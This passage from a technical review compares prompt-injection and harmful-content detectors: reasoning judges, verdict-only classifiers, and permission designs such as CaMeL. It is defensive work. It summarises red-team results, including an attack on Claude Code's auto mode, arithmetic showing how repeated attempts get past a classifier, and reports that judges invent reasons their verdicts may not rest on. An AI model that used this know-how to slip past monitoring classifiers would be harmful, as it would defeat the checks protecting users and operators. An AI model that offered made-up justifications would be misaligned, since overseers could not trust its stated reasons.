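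That overstates the benefit. The annotators reviewed only cases that counted against GuardReasoner, so corrections were almost certain to raise its score, and they had just read an argument for its verdict. Even so, some of the original labels were probably wrong, because Llama Guard 3 also scored slightly higher on the corrected set. Liu and colleagues accept that asking whether people agree with a model's reasoning is only a crude test of whether that reasoning explains the verdict.

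### Arguing both sides

A single judge may settle on a verdict early and then write reasons for it. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, tried to prevent this with three roles. One model argues that a text is harmless and another, working in parallel, argues that it is a prompt injection. A third reads both arguments and decides. (A different system with the same name, *CourtGuard* (2026), retrieves policy documents and has the two sides answer each other over two rounds.)

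Wu and Maslowski compared their design with a single judge, using three small models that can run on a local computer. They measured false alarms on 330 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, and detection on 5,000 injection attempts from an email-based challenge. The F1 scores come from another dataset, which mixes harmless prompts and jailbreaks.

| Model | False alarms: single judge → CourtGuard | Attacks caught: single judge → CourtGuard | F1: single judge → CourtGuard |
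|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.5% → 26.4% | 95.7% → 73.8% | 69.4% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 9.4% → 5.5% | 59.8% → 14.9% | 66.5% → 45.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.9% → 0.9% | 17.4% → 25.6% | 52.9% → 47.3% |

CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms with Gemma and Llama and the same number with Phi, but it was the worse detector overall. With Gemma, the change looks like the effect of a stricter threshold, which reduces both detections and false alarms. With Llama, false alarms fell by about two-fifths but detections fell by three-quarters, so the debate seems to have made the judge worse at telling attacks from harmless text.

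Wu and Maslowski suggest that the single judge benefits from committing to a verdict early. They noticed that its opening sentences often implied one, for instance by saying that a message looked innocent "at first glance", and they think it may draw on knowledge that it doesn't put into words. They didn't test this explanation. If it's correct, the reasons that a moderator would read don't fully explain the single judge's performance.

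### What the words cost

The most obvious drawback of reasoning in words is delay. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared open models with a verdict-only classifier made by their own company, Reflection. At its highest reasoning setting, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item, which would take almost nine seconds at an assumed speed of 200 tokens per second. The low setting cut the average to 146 tokens, but the model then caught fewer violations at a 5% false-alarm rate.

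GuardReasoner writes much less, about 260 tokens per query. Liu and colleagues report that the largest version takes 36 milliseconds per query, compared with 14 milliseconds for a model trained on the original labels without reasoning. But 260 tokens in 36 milliseconds is over 7,000 tokens per second, so the computer was almost certainly processing many queries at once, and a single user would wait longer than 36 milliseconds.

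The extra computation is smaller than the token counts suggest. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b used only three times as much per item as Reflection's classifier, which writes nothing, because the judge uses just 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. The total is still substantial for a large service. OpenAI says that in some recent launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. To reduce this, it uses small classifiers to select which content the judge examines, and it sometimes runs the judge in the background so users don't have to wait.

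A judge may refuse to assess an offensive text, leaving no usable verdict. Liu and colleagues recorded refusal rates of 25% to 46% for five general models, the newest from 2024, and counted each refusal as a verdict of "harmful". Refusal rates were lower in the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, where ten newer general models refused between 0.2% and 7.9% of cases, and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models refused 0.5% and 4.0%.

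A judge can also reach the limit on its reply length before it gives a verdict. OpenAI advises developers to state the output format at least twice and, ideally, to set no limit on the length of the reply. But without a limit, a developer can't promise users a maximum delay.

The judge's reasons may mislead. OpenAI warns in its technical report that the judge's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. GPT-4o already had the correct label when it wrote GuardReasoner's training examples, so they justify a known answer. A model trained on them can learn to write plausible justifications without learning how to reach the answer. In use, though, GuardReasoner writes its reasons before its verdict and without the label, so the reasons can still influence the result.

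Deleting a rule can show whether a verdict depends on it. *LPG* (2026) ran this test on texts that broke a written policy, removing only the violated rules so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%, although its F1 with the full policy was about the same as Qwen3-4B's with reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to tie verdicts more closely to the written rules. But in the remaining 18% of cases, the reasoning model still flagged the text, so its verdict can't have depended on the deleted rule.

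### Written policies without written reasons

A developer no longer needs a judge that writes free text to get a changeable policy. Jev takes its questions at the time of use, and in August 2026 the French company Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier designed for written safety policies. *Introducing Shieldstral* describes the policy as a plain-language question that a developer can change without retraining the model. The input consists of an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the text to classify. The application then reads a probability from a single token, as with Llama Guard.

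*Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) describes a demonstration that uses one copy of the model for both a public support chat and an internal tool for security researchers, changing only the written context and question. Advocates of a judge that reasons in words are right that context matters, but here the developer supplies it as input and the model writes no reasoning about it.

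Mistral trained Shieldstral on pairs of easily confused categories (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026, *Shieldstral*). Another model rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one. Shieldstral then received the same text with a question about each rule, and had to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A model that only recognised unpleasant content would get half of these answers wrong. Adding the rewritten texts to the public training data raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set of categories that the researchers had designed separately.

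Tests by Mistral and by Reflection allow a direct comparison between Mistral's model and the smaller of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models at its highest reasoning setting. Reflection sells neither model but has a competing product.

| Test | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral: F1 on text safety | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Mistral: F1 on unfamiliar policies | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reflection: F1 on requests | 73.5% | 76.5% |
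| Reflection: F1 on responses | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Reflection: harmful requests caught at 5% false alarms | 40.4% | 66.1% |
| Reflection: harmful responses caught at 5% false alarms | 65.7% | 35.4% |

The last two rows differ so much partly because of how a reasoning judge produces a score. A developer can take the score from the judge's probabilities at the point where it gives its verdict, but Ovalle and colleagues found that these tend to be close to 0 or 1. At its normal setting, the judge flagged 4.8% of safe requests, which was already within the limit. It flagged 10.1% of safe responses, so meeting the limit required a much stricter threshold, which also removed many correct flags. With a limit of 10%, it would have caught 67% of harmful responses.

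*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that takes the task definitions and labels as input along with the text. This weakens the argument that a small classifier has to be retrained for every new task.

### What still favors a reasoning judge

On unfamiliar policies, the reasoning judge kept a lead of about three points. Calvi and colleagues attribute the lead partly to the judge's larger size and partly to its reasoning, which can break a new policy down into more familiar ones, but the test doesn't separate the two effects.

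Rules that depend on each other are a stronger argument for a judge that reasons in words. Mistral AI's documentation for Shieldstral 1.0 3B advises developers to ask about one policy at a time, but real policies contain exceptions. In an example from SafePyramid, a chatbot that advises on using someone's social media posts must say that it isn't giving legal advice. An exception waives this rule when the user is under deadline pressure, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting material until a lawyer has cleared it.

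Zhang and colleagues asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke, under policies averaging 16 to 33 rules. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort made little difference when the rules were independent. On a score that gives credit for near matches, the extra reasoning added 5.5 points when the policy had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points when the policy also used invented concepts that the model couldn't have been trained on.

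Smaller judges did much worse. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model listed exactly the right rules in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when they had exceptions and conditions. The second figure rose to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and laid out the relevant context. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out which rules affect each other, and a person can do that once, when writing the policy. A developer could then ask a verdict-only classifier about each rule and each exception separately and combine the answers in code. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Shieldstral, so it's unclear how well this would work.

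A verdict-only classifier can't fully replace a judge's written reasons. It can identify the broken rule if the developer asks about each rule separately, but it can't point to the passage that broke the rule or explain how the rule applies. An application can get both from a judge that it calls only for flagged texts, which avoids most of the delay and expense. A moderator can check the judge's explanation against the post, so it matters little in that case whether the stated reasons actually produced the verdict. It matters much more when a company gives the explanation to a user as the grounds for a ban.

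## The case against relying on any detector

An application can use a verdict-only classifier and a reasoning judge in the same way, letting the agent go ahead if the verdict is "safe". People who hold the third view accept that detectors catch many attacks, but they object to letting the agent act on the basis of that verdict.

### Averages and worst cases

When people were proposing to screen incoming text with a second model, Willison (September 2022) replied in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will look for the other 1% and find it. SQL injection has a known fix, so if an attack gets through, a programmer forgot to apply the fix and the remedy is to apply it. But when a classifier misses an attack, its developer can retrain it on that attack but can't know what else it misses.

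A detection rate is an average over a set of test cases, which is the right measure for accidental faults. A filter that catches 99% of badly scanned invoices in a fair test will probably catch about 99% next month, because nobody is smudging pages to get past it. But if $m(x)$ is the chance that a classifier misses attack $x$, a test estimates the average of $m(x)$, while an attacker looks for the $x$ that makes it highest.

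Most verdict-only classifiers give a text the same score every time, so $m(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for them. If such a classifier catches 99% of 10,000 test attacks, the other 100 will get past it whenever someone sends them.

### A hundred attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all of 100 attempts is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds with probability

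$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts. The same formula gives the chance of at least one success for other miss rates.

| Share of attempts missed | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If an improved classifier misses a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get one through, which may take little extra effort if a program sends them.

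Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher than 63%. Sending the same text 100 times to a classifier that always scores it the same way amounts to one attempt, and 100 slight variations may not be much better. In an extreme case, 1% of attackers know a trick that always works and the rest never succeed. The average miss rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker has a 1% chance of success whether they make one attempt or a hundred.

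Willison describes a public challenge in 2026 in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it. All of them failed. With an independent 1% chance each time, about 60 should have succeeded, so the simple calculation can be far off. The assistant's defence was its model's training and some written rules, so the challenge did not test a classifier. Willison was surprised by the result but still saw no guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

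The chance is higher than 63% if the attacker learns from each failure. A text that gets through once will usually work again, and other people can copy it. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks don't measure this risk. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found that most defences that had stopped a fixed attack let through a meaningful share of the new ones.

Willison still doesn't rely on detection, although it has become good in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans, so that a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions and the user isn't asked each time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports two tests of this mode. In the first, testers slipped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid developers. Only 13.6% of the developers refused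 the command, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of them. In the second, an outside company made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded.

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 4%. Neither figure applies to attacks unlike the ones tested. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The agent never obeyed an injected instruction in that attack, as Willison acknowledged after a reader pointed this out, so the result doesn't contradict the 720 failures. In a few runs, the classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked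 the agent's attempt to stop it.

Willison agrees that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every action. But he also agrees with Rehberger that an agent at risk of attack should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys to steal.

### Judgment and authorization

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director there. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them, but a language model has no such boundary. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

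David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fix this one and should plan for it to fail. A developer should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use, and then limit those tools with ordinary code that doesn't depend on a model's classification. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

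David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant that has read a stranger's email should be able to do only what its owner would let the stranger do.

Jev made the issue more pressing because it is cheap enough to check every action an agent takes. In *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, Karo and ToxSec (2026) recommend using it to spot suspicious tool calls and decide which ones need review. They call this judgment and distinguish it from authorization, which they think a model should not provide.

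Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds. A classifier reads a customer's message and gives a 0.97 probability that the request is genuine. Separately, the payment system allows refunds of up to $50, and only on the signed-in customer's orders. A persuasive message might raise the classifier's score, but it can't change who is signed in or the $50 limit. Red Hat's *AI security identity and access control* states the principle that authorization must not depend on how a model interprets a request. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* suggests giving agents fewer capabilities "so there is less to judge in the first place".

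### Limiting what an agent can do

Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these blocks the theft, and Willison says in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that the ability to send information out is generally the easiest to remove. This doesn't stop every attack, since an agent with no outside connection could still delete files if it followed instructions in a document.

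Fixed rules can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's Claude chatbot has a tool for opening web pages, and a rule in ordinary code limits which addresses it can open, so that an attacker can't make it send out private data in a web address. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had found a gap in this rule and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by narrowing the rule. Once someone finds a mistake in a fixed rule, the developer knows what to change, which is the advantage Willison claimed for the SQL injection fix in 2022.

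*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) takes a more general approach. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build such an agent.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still be able to do |
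|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a malicious document put in the wrong group |
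| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads any untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its final reply | Influence the step that comes before the deletion |

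The map-reduce pattern limits a model to fixed answers and doesn't try to detect attacks. If an assistant has to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An injection in a file can cause that file to be wrongly included, but it can't make the assistant email other files.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

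CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Willison welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program. If the user asks for a summary of the meeting notes to go to a colleague called Anna, the program might look like this:

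```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email(to="anna@example.com", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The quarantined model reads the notes, but it has no tools. If someone has added an instruction to the notes to send a copy to another address, that instruction is only data, and the program has no step that would send a second email. The added text could still distort the summary Anna receives.

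A different request might take the recipient's address from the notes, and then an attacker could change where the email goes. To prevent this, CaMeL labels each value with its source and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, it could refuse to email private notes to anyone who isn't a permitted reader.

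In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL without these policies let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category with one of the models. With them, it blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent gave tasks to others, and each ran CaMeL separately. An agent could treat text as untrusted and then include it in its instructions to the next agent, which treated it as trusted. With CaMeL's policies switched off, attacks in their benchmark succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. A version that kept instructions and data separate between agents reduced this to 0.0%.

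### What the limits cost

These designs work by restricting what an agent can do, which also blocks some useful actions. *AgentSys* (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as sending emails and checking calendars. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. With a lighter defence that marks outside text as data, it completed 60%, but far more attacks succeeded. A detector from ProtectAI also cut the completion rate sharply, to 41%, so replacing the restrictions with a classifier doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

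The loss of usefulness may be partly temporary. The model in that test was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and weak models struggle to write a whole program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried their version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss shrank as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a newer design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security while completing about as many tasks as a system with no defence.

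CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays 10 to 100 times those of an undefended agent, while small classifiers added almost nothing.

Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. An attacker could still use misleading images or page elements to push an agent down the wrong branch, but could not add a new action.

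Stronger models won't remove the drawback when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. If someone tells an assistant to open a file and follow its instructions, the file is both data and instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, found that most can't support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads. The developer then has to refuse the task, ask a person to approve each step, or accept the risk. The Claude Code test suggests that people are poor at approving steps.

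### What detectors can still do

Limits on an agent's actions don't help when the user asks for something harmful. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and builds its program from that request. If the user asks for a cruel message to send to a classmate, the model can write it without using a tool or reading any outside text, so limiting its permissions doesn't prevent this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that several of their patterns also don't prevent injections in the user's own message. An application that has to refuse harmful requests needs a model that can recognise them, either the main model or a separate classifier.

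Willison conceded in 2022 that 95% protection may be enough for some applications. A chatbot that occasionally writes something offensive at a user's request usually does less damage than an agent that sends a company's files to a stranger.

A detector can also reduce the number of injections that the system's permissions have to stop. Suppose it misses 1% of attempts, and a mistake in the permissions lets 2% of those missed attempts do harm. If the two failures are independent, 0.02% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% with the detector alone to about 2%. These failures are more likely to be independent than those of two classifiers trained on similar examples, because badly written permissions and misread texts have different causes. But if an attacker has found a text that gets past the detector, only the permissions can prevent harm.

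Detection also gives the operator a chance to respond before the attacker succeeds. David C recommends logging what the model does, including failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may show up in the logs. If an operator blocks an account after three flags, an attacker limited to that account has about a 3% chance of getting one attempt past a classifier with a 1% miss rate, compared with 63% if the attacker could make 100 attempts. Blocking works less well if the attacker can open new accounts or practise on a downloaded copy of the classifier. It would also block ordinary users, since at a 1% false-alarm rate someone who sends 300 harmless messages would collect three flags on average.

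## Whether reasoning before the verdict improves detection

Even an application with tight permissions needs a detector for some jobs, such as refusing harmful requests, and its developer has to decide whether the detector should reason before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues attributed GuardReasoner's better F1 to reasoning. But F1 at a model's default setting doesn't measure how many harmful texts the model would catch if it were limited to a few false alarms.

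### Accuracy and detection at 1% false alarms

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks. In safety classification, the models decided whether a user's request or a chatbot's response was safe. In hallucination detection, they decided whether a supplied document supported an answer.

Five general-purpose models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, reasoned only when prompted to. Three others, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reason by default, and the researchers turned this off by inserting an empty reasoning block. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the GuardReasoner training data, and to detect hallucinations they used two versions of Lynx, a Llama model already trained for that task. They tested safety detection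 on nine public datasets of requests and responses, and hallucination detection on six datasets of questions and answers.

The researchers calculated each score from the probabilities at the verdict token, as with Llama Guard. With reasoning switched on, they did this after the model finished reasoning. They measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and the detection rate at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 1%. The safety results follow.

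| Model | Accuracy: without → with reasoning | Harmful texts caught at 1% false alarms: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
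| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for seven of the nine models, though four of those gains were under 1.5 points. At a 1% false alarm rate, every model caught fewer harmful texts with reasoning, and some caught fewer than half as many.

Even the accuracy gains may come more from the threshold than from better classification. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without it. Yet its AUROC was higher without reasoning, at 0.950 against 0.921. The model therefore ranked the texts better without reasoning, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for separating them. Across all the safety data, seven of the nine models had a higher AUROC without reasoning. A developer could probably have matched much of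 the accuracy gain by moving the threshold.

Reasoning helped more with hallucination detection than with safety classification. In hallucination detection, it raised accuracy for nine of the ten models tested and AUROC for seven. The smaller Lynx model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.0%. With false alarms limited to 1%, all ten models caught fewer hallucinations when they reasoned first, but most caught more at a limit of 15%. In safety classification, all nine models still did worse with reasoning at a limit of 5%.

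Some individual test sets were exceptions. On questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised the share of hallucinations QwQ-32B detected from 26.6% to 70.6% when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of sound answers at its default threshold, so the threshold needed little adjustment to reach 1%.

### Why confident mistakes cost so much

When it reasoned before its verdict, the fine-tuned Llama flagged 76.9% of harmful texts at a threshold of 0.5, but also 15.3% of harmless ones. At that rate, a million harmless messages would produce 153,000 false alarms. To reduce these to 10,000, a developer has to raise the threshold. The classifier would still catch most of the harmful texts it caught before if false alarms score around 0.6 and correct flags around 0.95.

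But reasoning pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the scores of texts that the model got wrong. A threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also removed most of the correct flags, and detection fell to 13.8%. On XSTest, a small set of chatbot responses, the model caught 97.4% of the harmful ones at its default setting but none when false alarms were limited to 1%. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at that limit, more of its scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to have lower scores.

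Detection fell because harmless and harmful texts became mixed together at the very top of the ranking. Extreme scores alone don't reduce detection. If reasoning pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the texts in the same order, a developer could set the threshold at 0.999 and detect harmful texts just as well.

Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. The average over all the harmless texts that the model ended up flagging rose in the same way on both tasks. This average overstates the effect, because texts selected for a high final score tend to show a rise. The spread of scores over all the texts avoids this selection and shows the same overconfidence.

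Overconfident mistakes are probably also why gpt-oss-safeguard, with its similarly extreme scores, did so badly on responses in Reflection's test.

### Confidence stated in words

Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, but a developer can still prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared this score with one based on token probabilities on QwQ-32B, using a single prompt that asked for both a verdict and a confidence score. The table shows the average share of harmful texts caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

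| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated in words | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The stated confidence detected no harmful texts on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model using only a few distinct values. Suppose it answers "unsafe, 100" for 20 of 1,000 harmless texts. No threshold can separate those 20 from the harmful texts that also got 100, so the strictest setting that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and staying under 1% requires flagging nothing. Token probabilities can differ in the third or fourth decimal place, which leaves room for a threshold between them. The two scores otherwise ranked the texts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it.

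Reasoning therefore improved detection based on stated confidence but worsened detection based on token probability. Token probability without reasoning gave the best result in the table by a wide margin, so reasoning isn't a good choice here. A developer who can see only stated confidence has more reason to let the model reason, but should first check whether that score can meet a strict false-alarm limit at all.

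The wording of the prompt also affects detection. With reasoning, QwQ-32B caught 8.1% of harmful texts under the ordinary prompt and 16.8% under the prompt that asked for its confidence. In a separate test, the researchers told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, this instruction raised detection with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Both models still did better overall without reasoning.

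Averaging the scores from the modes with and without reasoning worked better. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, the average matched or beat the better mode on each test set, and it caught 79.2% on the Covid-19 questions. On safety, across the five general models, the average came within about three points of the detection rate without reasoning and was sometimes slightly above it. But the developer has to pay for reasoning on every text to get roughly the same detection rate as from a single token.

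### Whether the reasoning changes anything

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, removed the reasoning from the training as well. Na trained two versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's examples, one to write the reasoning and the verdict and the other to write only the verdict. Both had an average F1 of 81.4. With T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.0 to 73.0. A 395-million-parameter encoder trained only on verdicts scored 82.9.

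At a 1% false-alarm rate, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because the two models have different architectures, but Chegini and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the same Llama model with and without reasoning.

Na thinks that the model settles on a verdict before it writes any reasons. When Na had it write its reasoning several times for the same text, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of inputs. That is weak evidence, since reasoning that reliably corrected a bad first impression would also produce the same verdict every time. Na's better evidence comes from a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states at the point of the verdict. It gave "harmful" an average probability of about 0.67 both there and near the start of the reasoning. But the average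 can stay the same while the probabilities for individual texts move in opposite directions, and one message in the Apple study went from 9% to 99%.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety? (2026)* examined the related question of whether reasoning improves a model's own decision to refuse a request. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same outcome with or without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, three models, including Qwen3-8B, tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards refusing. No model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

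Llama 3 8B shows the same kind of shift in the Apple data. Without reasoning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those but wrongly flagged 63 others. Its overall accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, so it must have missed many more harmful texts. Much of the effect of reasoning was to make the model more lenient, which a higher threshold can do without any reasoning.

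The best opposing evidence comes from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). Its model writes the strongest case that a prompt is harmless and the strongest case that it is harmful, then compares the two before giving a verdict. This is somewhat like CourtGuard's debate, but within a single model. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three.

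Ordinary reasoning lowered F1 in all nine combinations compared with no reasoning, in one case from 81 to 53. Islam and colleagues point to the usual training loss, which is averaged over every token, so the one-word verdict contributes little when there are hundreds of words of reasoning. They instead averaged the loss separately for the reasoning, verdict, explanation and formatting, then added the four averages using chosen weights.

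Together, the two-sided reasoning and the new penalty raised F1 on data unlike the training data in five of six tests, by 0.2 to 6.3 points, and lowered it by 3.2 points in the other. The gain is modest but useful, since developers most want improvement on unfamiliar data. However, the comparison does not include a model with the new penalty and no reasoning, so the reasoning may not have caused the gain. F1 scores also don't show how well the model would perform at a 1% false alarm rate.

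### Verdicts that have to be worked out

Some verdicts require several steps, such as checking each claim in an answer against a document. In *SHAM-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark in which models mark the made-up passages in a text, reasoning raised the average F1 of Qwen3-4B, a small general model, from 0.30 to 0.44, but the effect varied by task. The largest gain was on answers to questions about a supplied text, where F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.65. On biographies, F1 fell slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33. Reasoning seems to help most when the model has something to compare the text with.

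*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), a Scale AI study, compared 14 decision models with four free-form judges. It tested how well they judge answers and did not measure how well they detect injections, jailbreaks or harmful content. In the main tests, a model saw a user's request and two or more responses and picked the best one. Subramanian ran each pair in both orders because models sometimes favor the first response.

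The free-form judges had the same criteria and returned only a verdict and a probability, but two of them could reason first. In the three benchmarks below, judges must pick the correct response (JudgeBench, 350 pairs), the response that follows the user's instructions (LLMBar, 419 pairs) or the best of four responses (RewardBench 2, 300 items).

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
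| 14 decision models, lowest to highest | 66.6–84.6% | 64.0–88.5% | 57.3–87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

Five of the decision models, including Jev, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five benchmarks used for that comparison. Having a fixed set of answers therefore does little to lower the stronger decision models' performance. Not reasoning does lower it, but how much depends on the question. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by 8.7 points on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is right, but by only 1.8 points on LLMBar.

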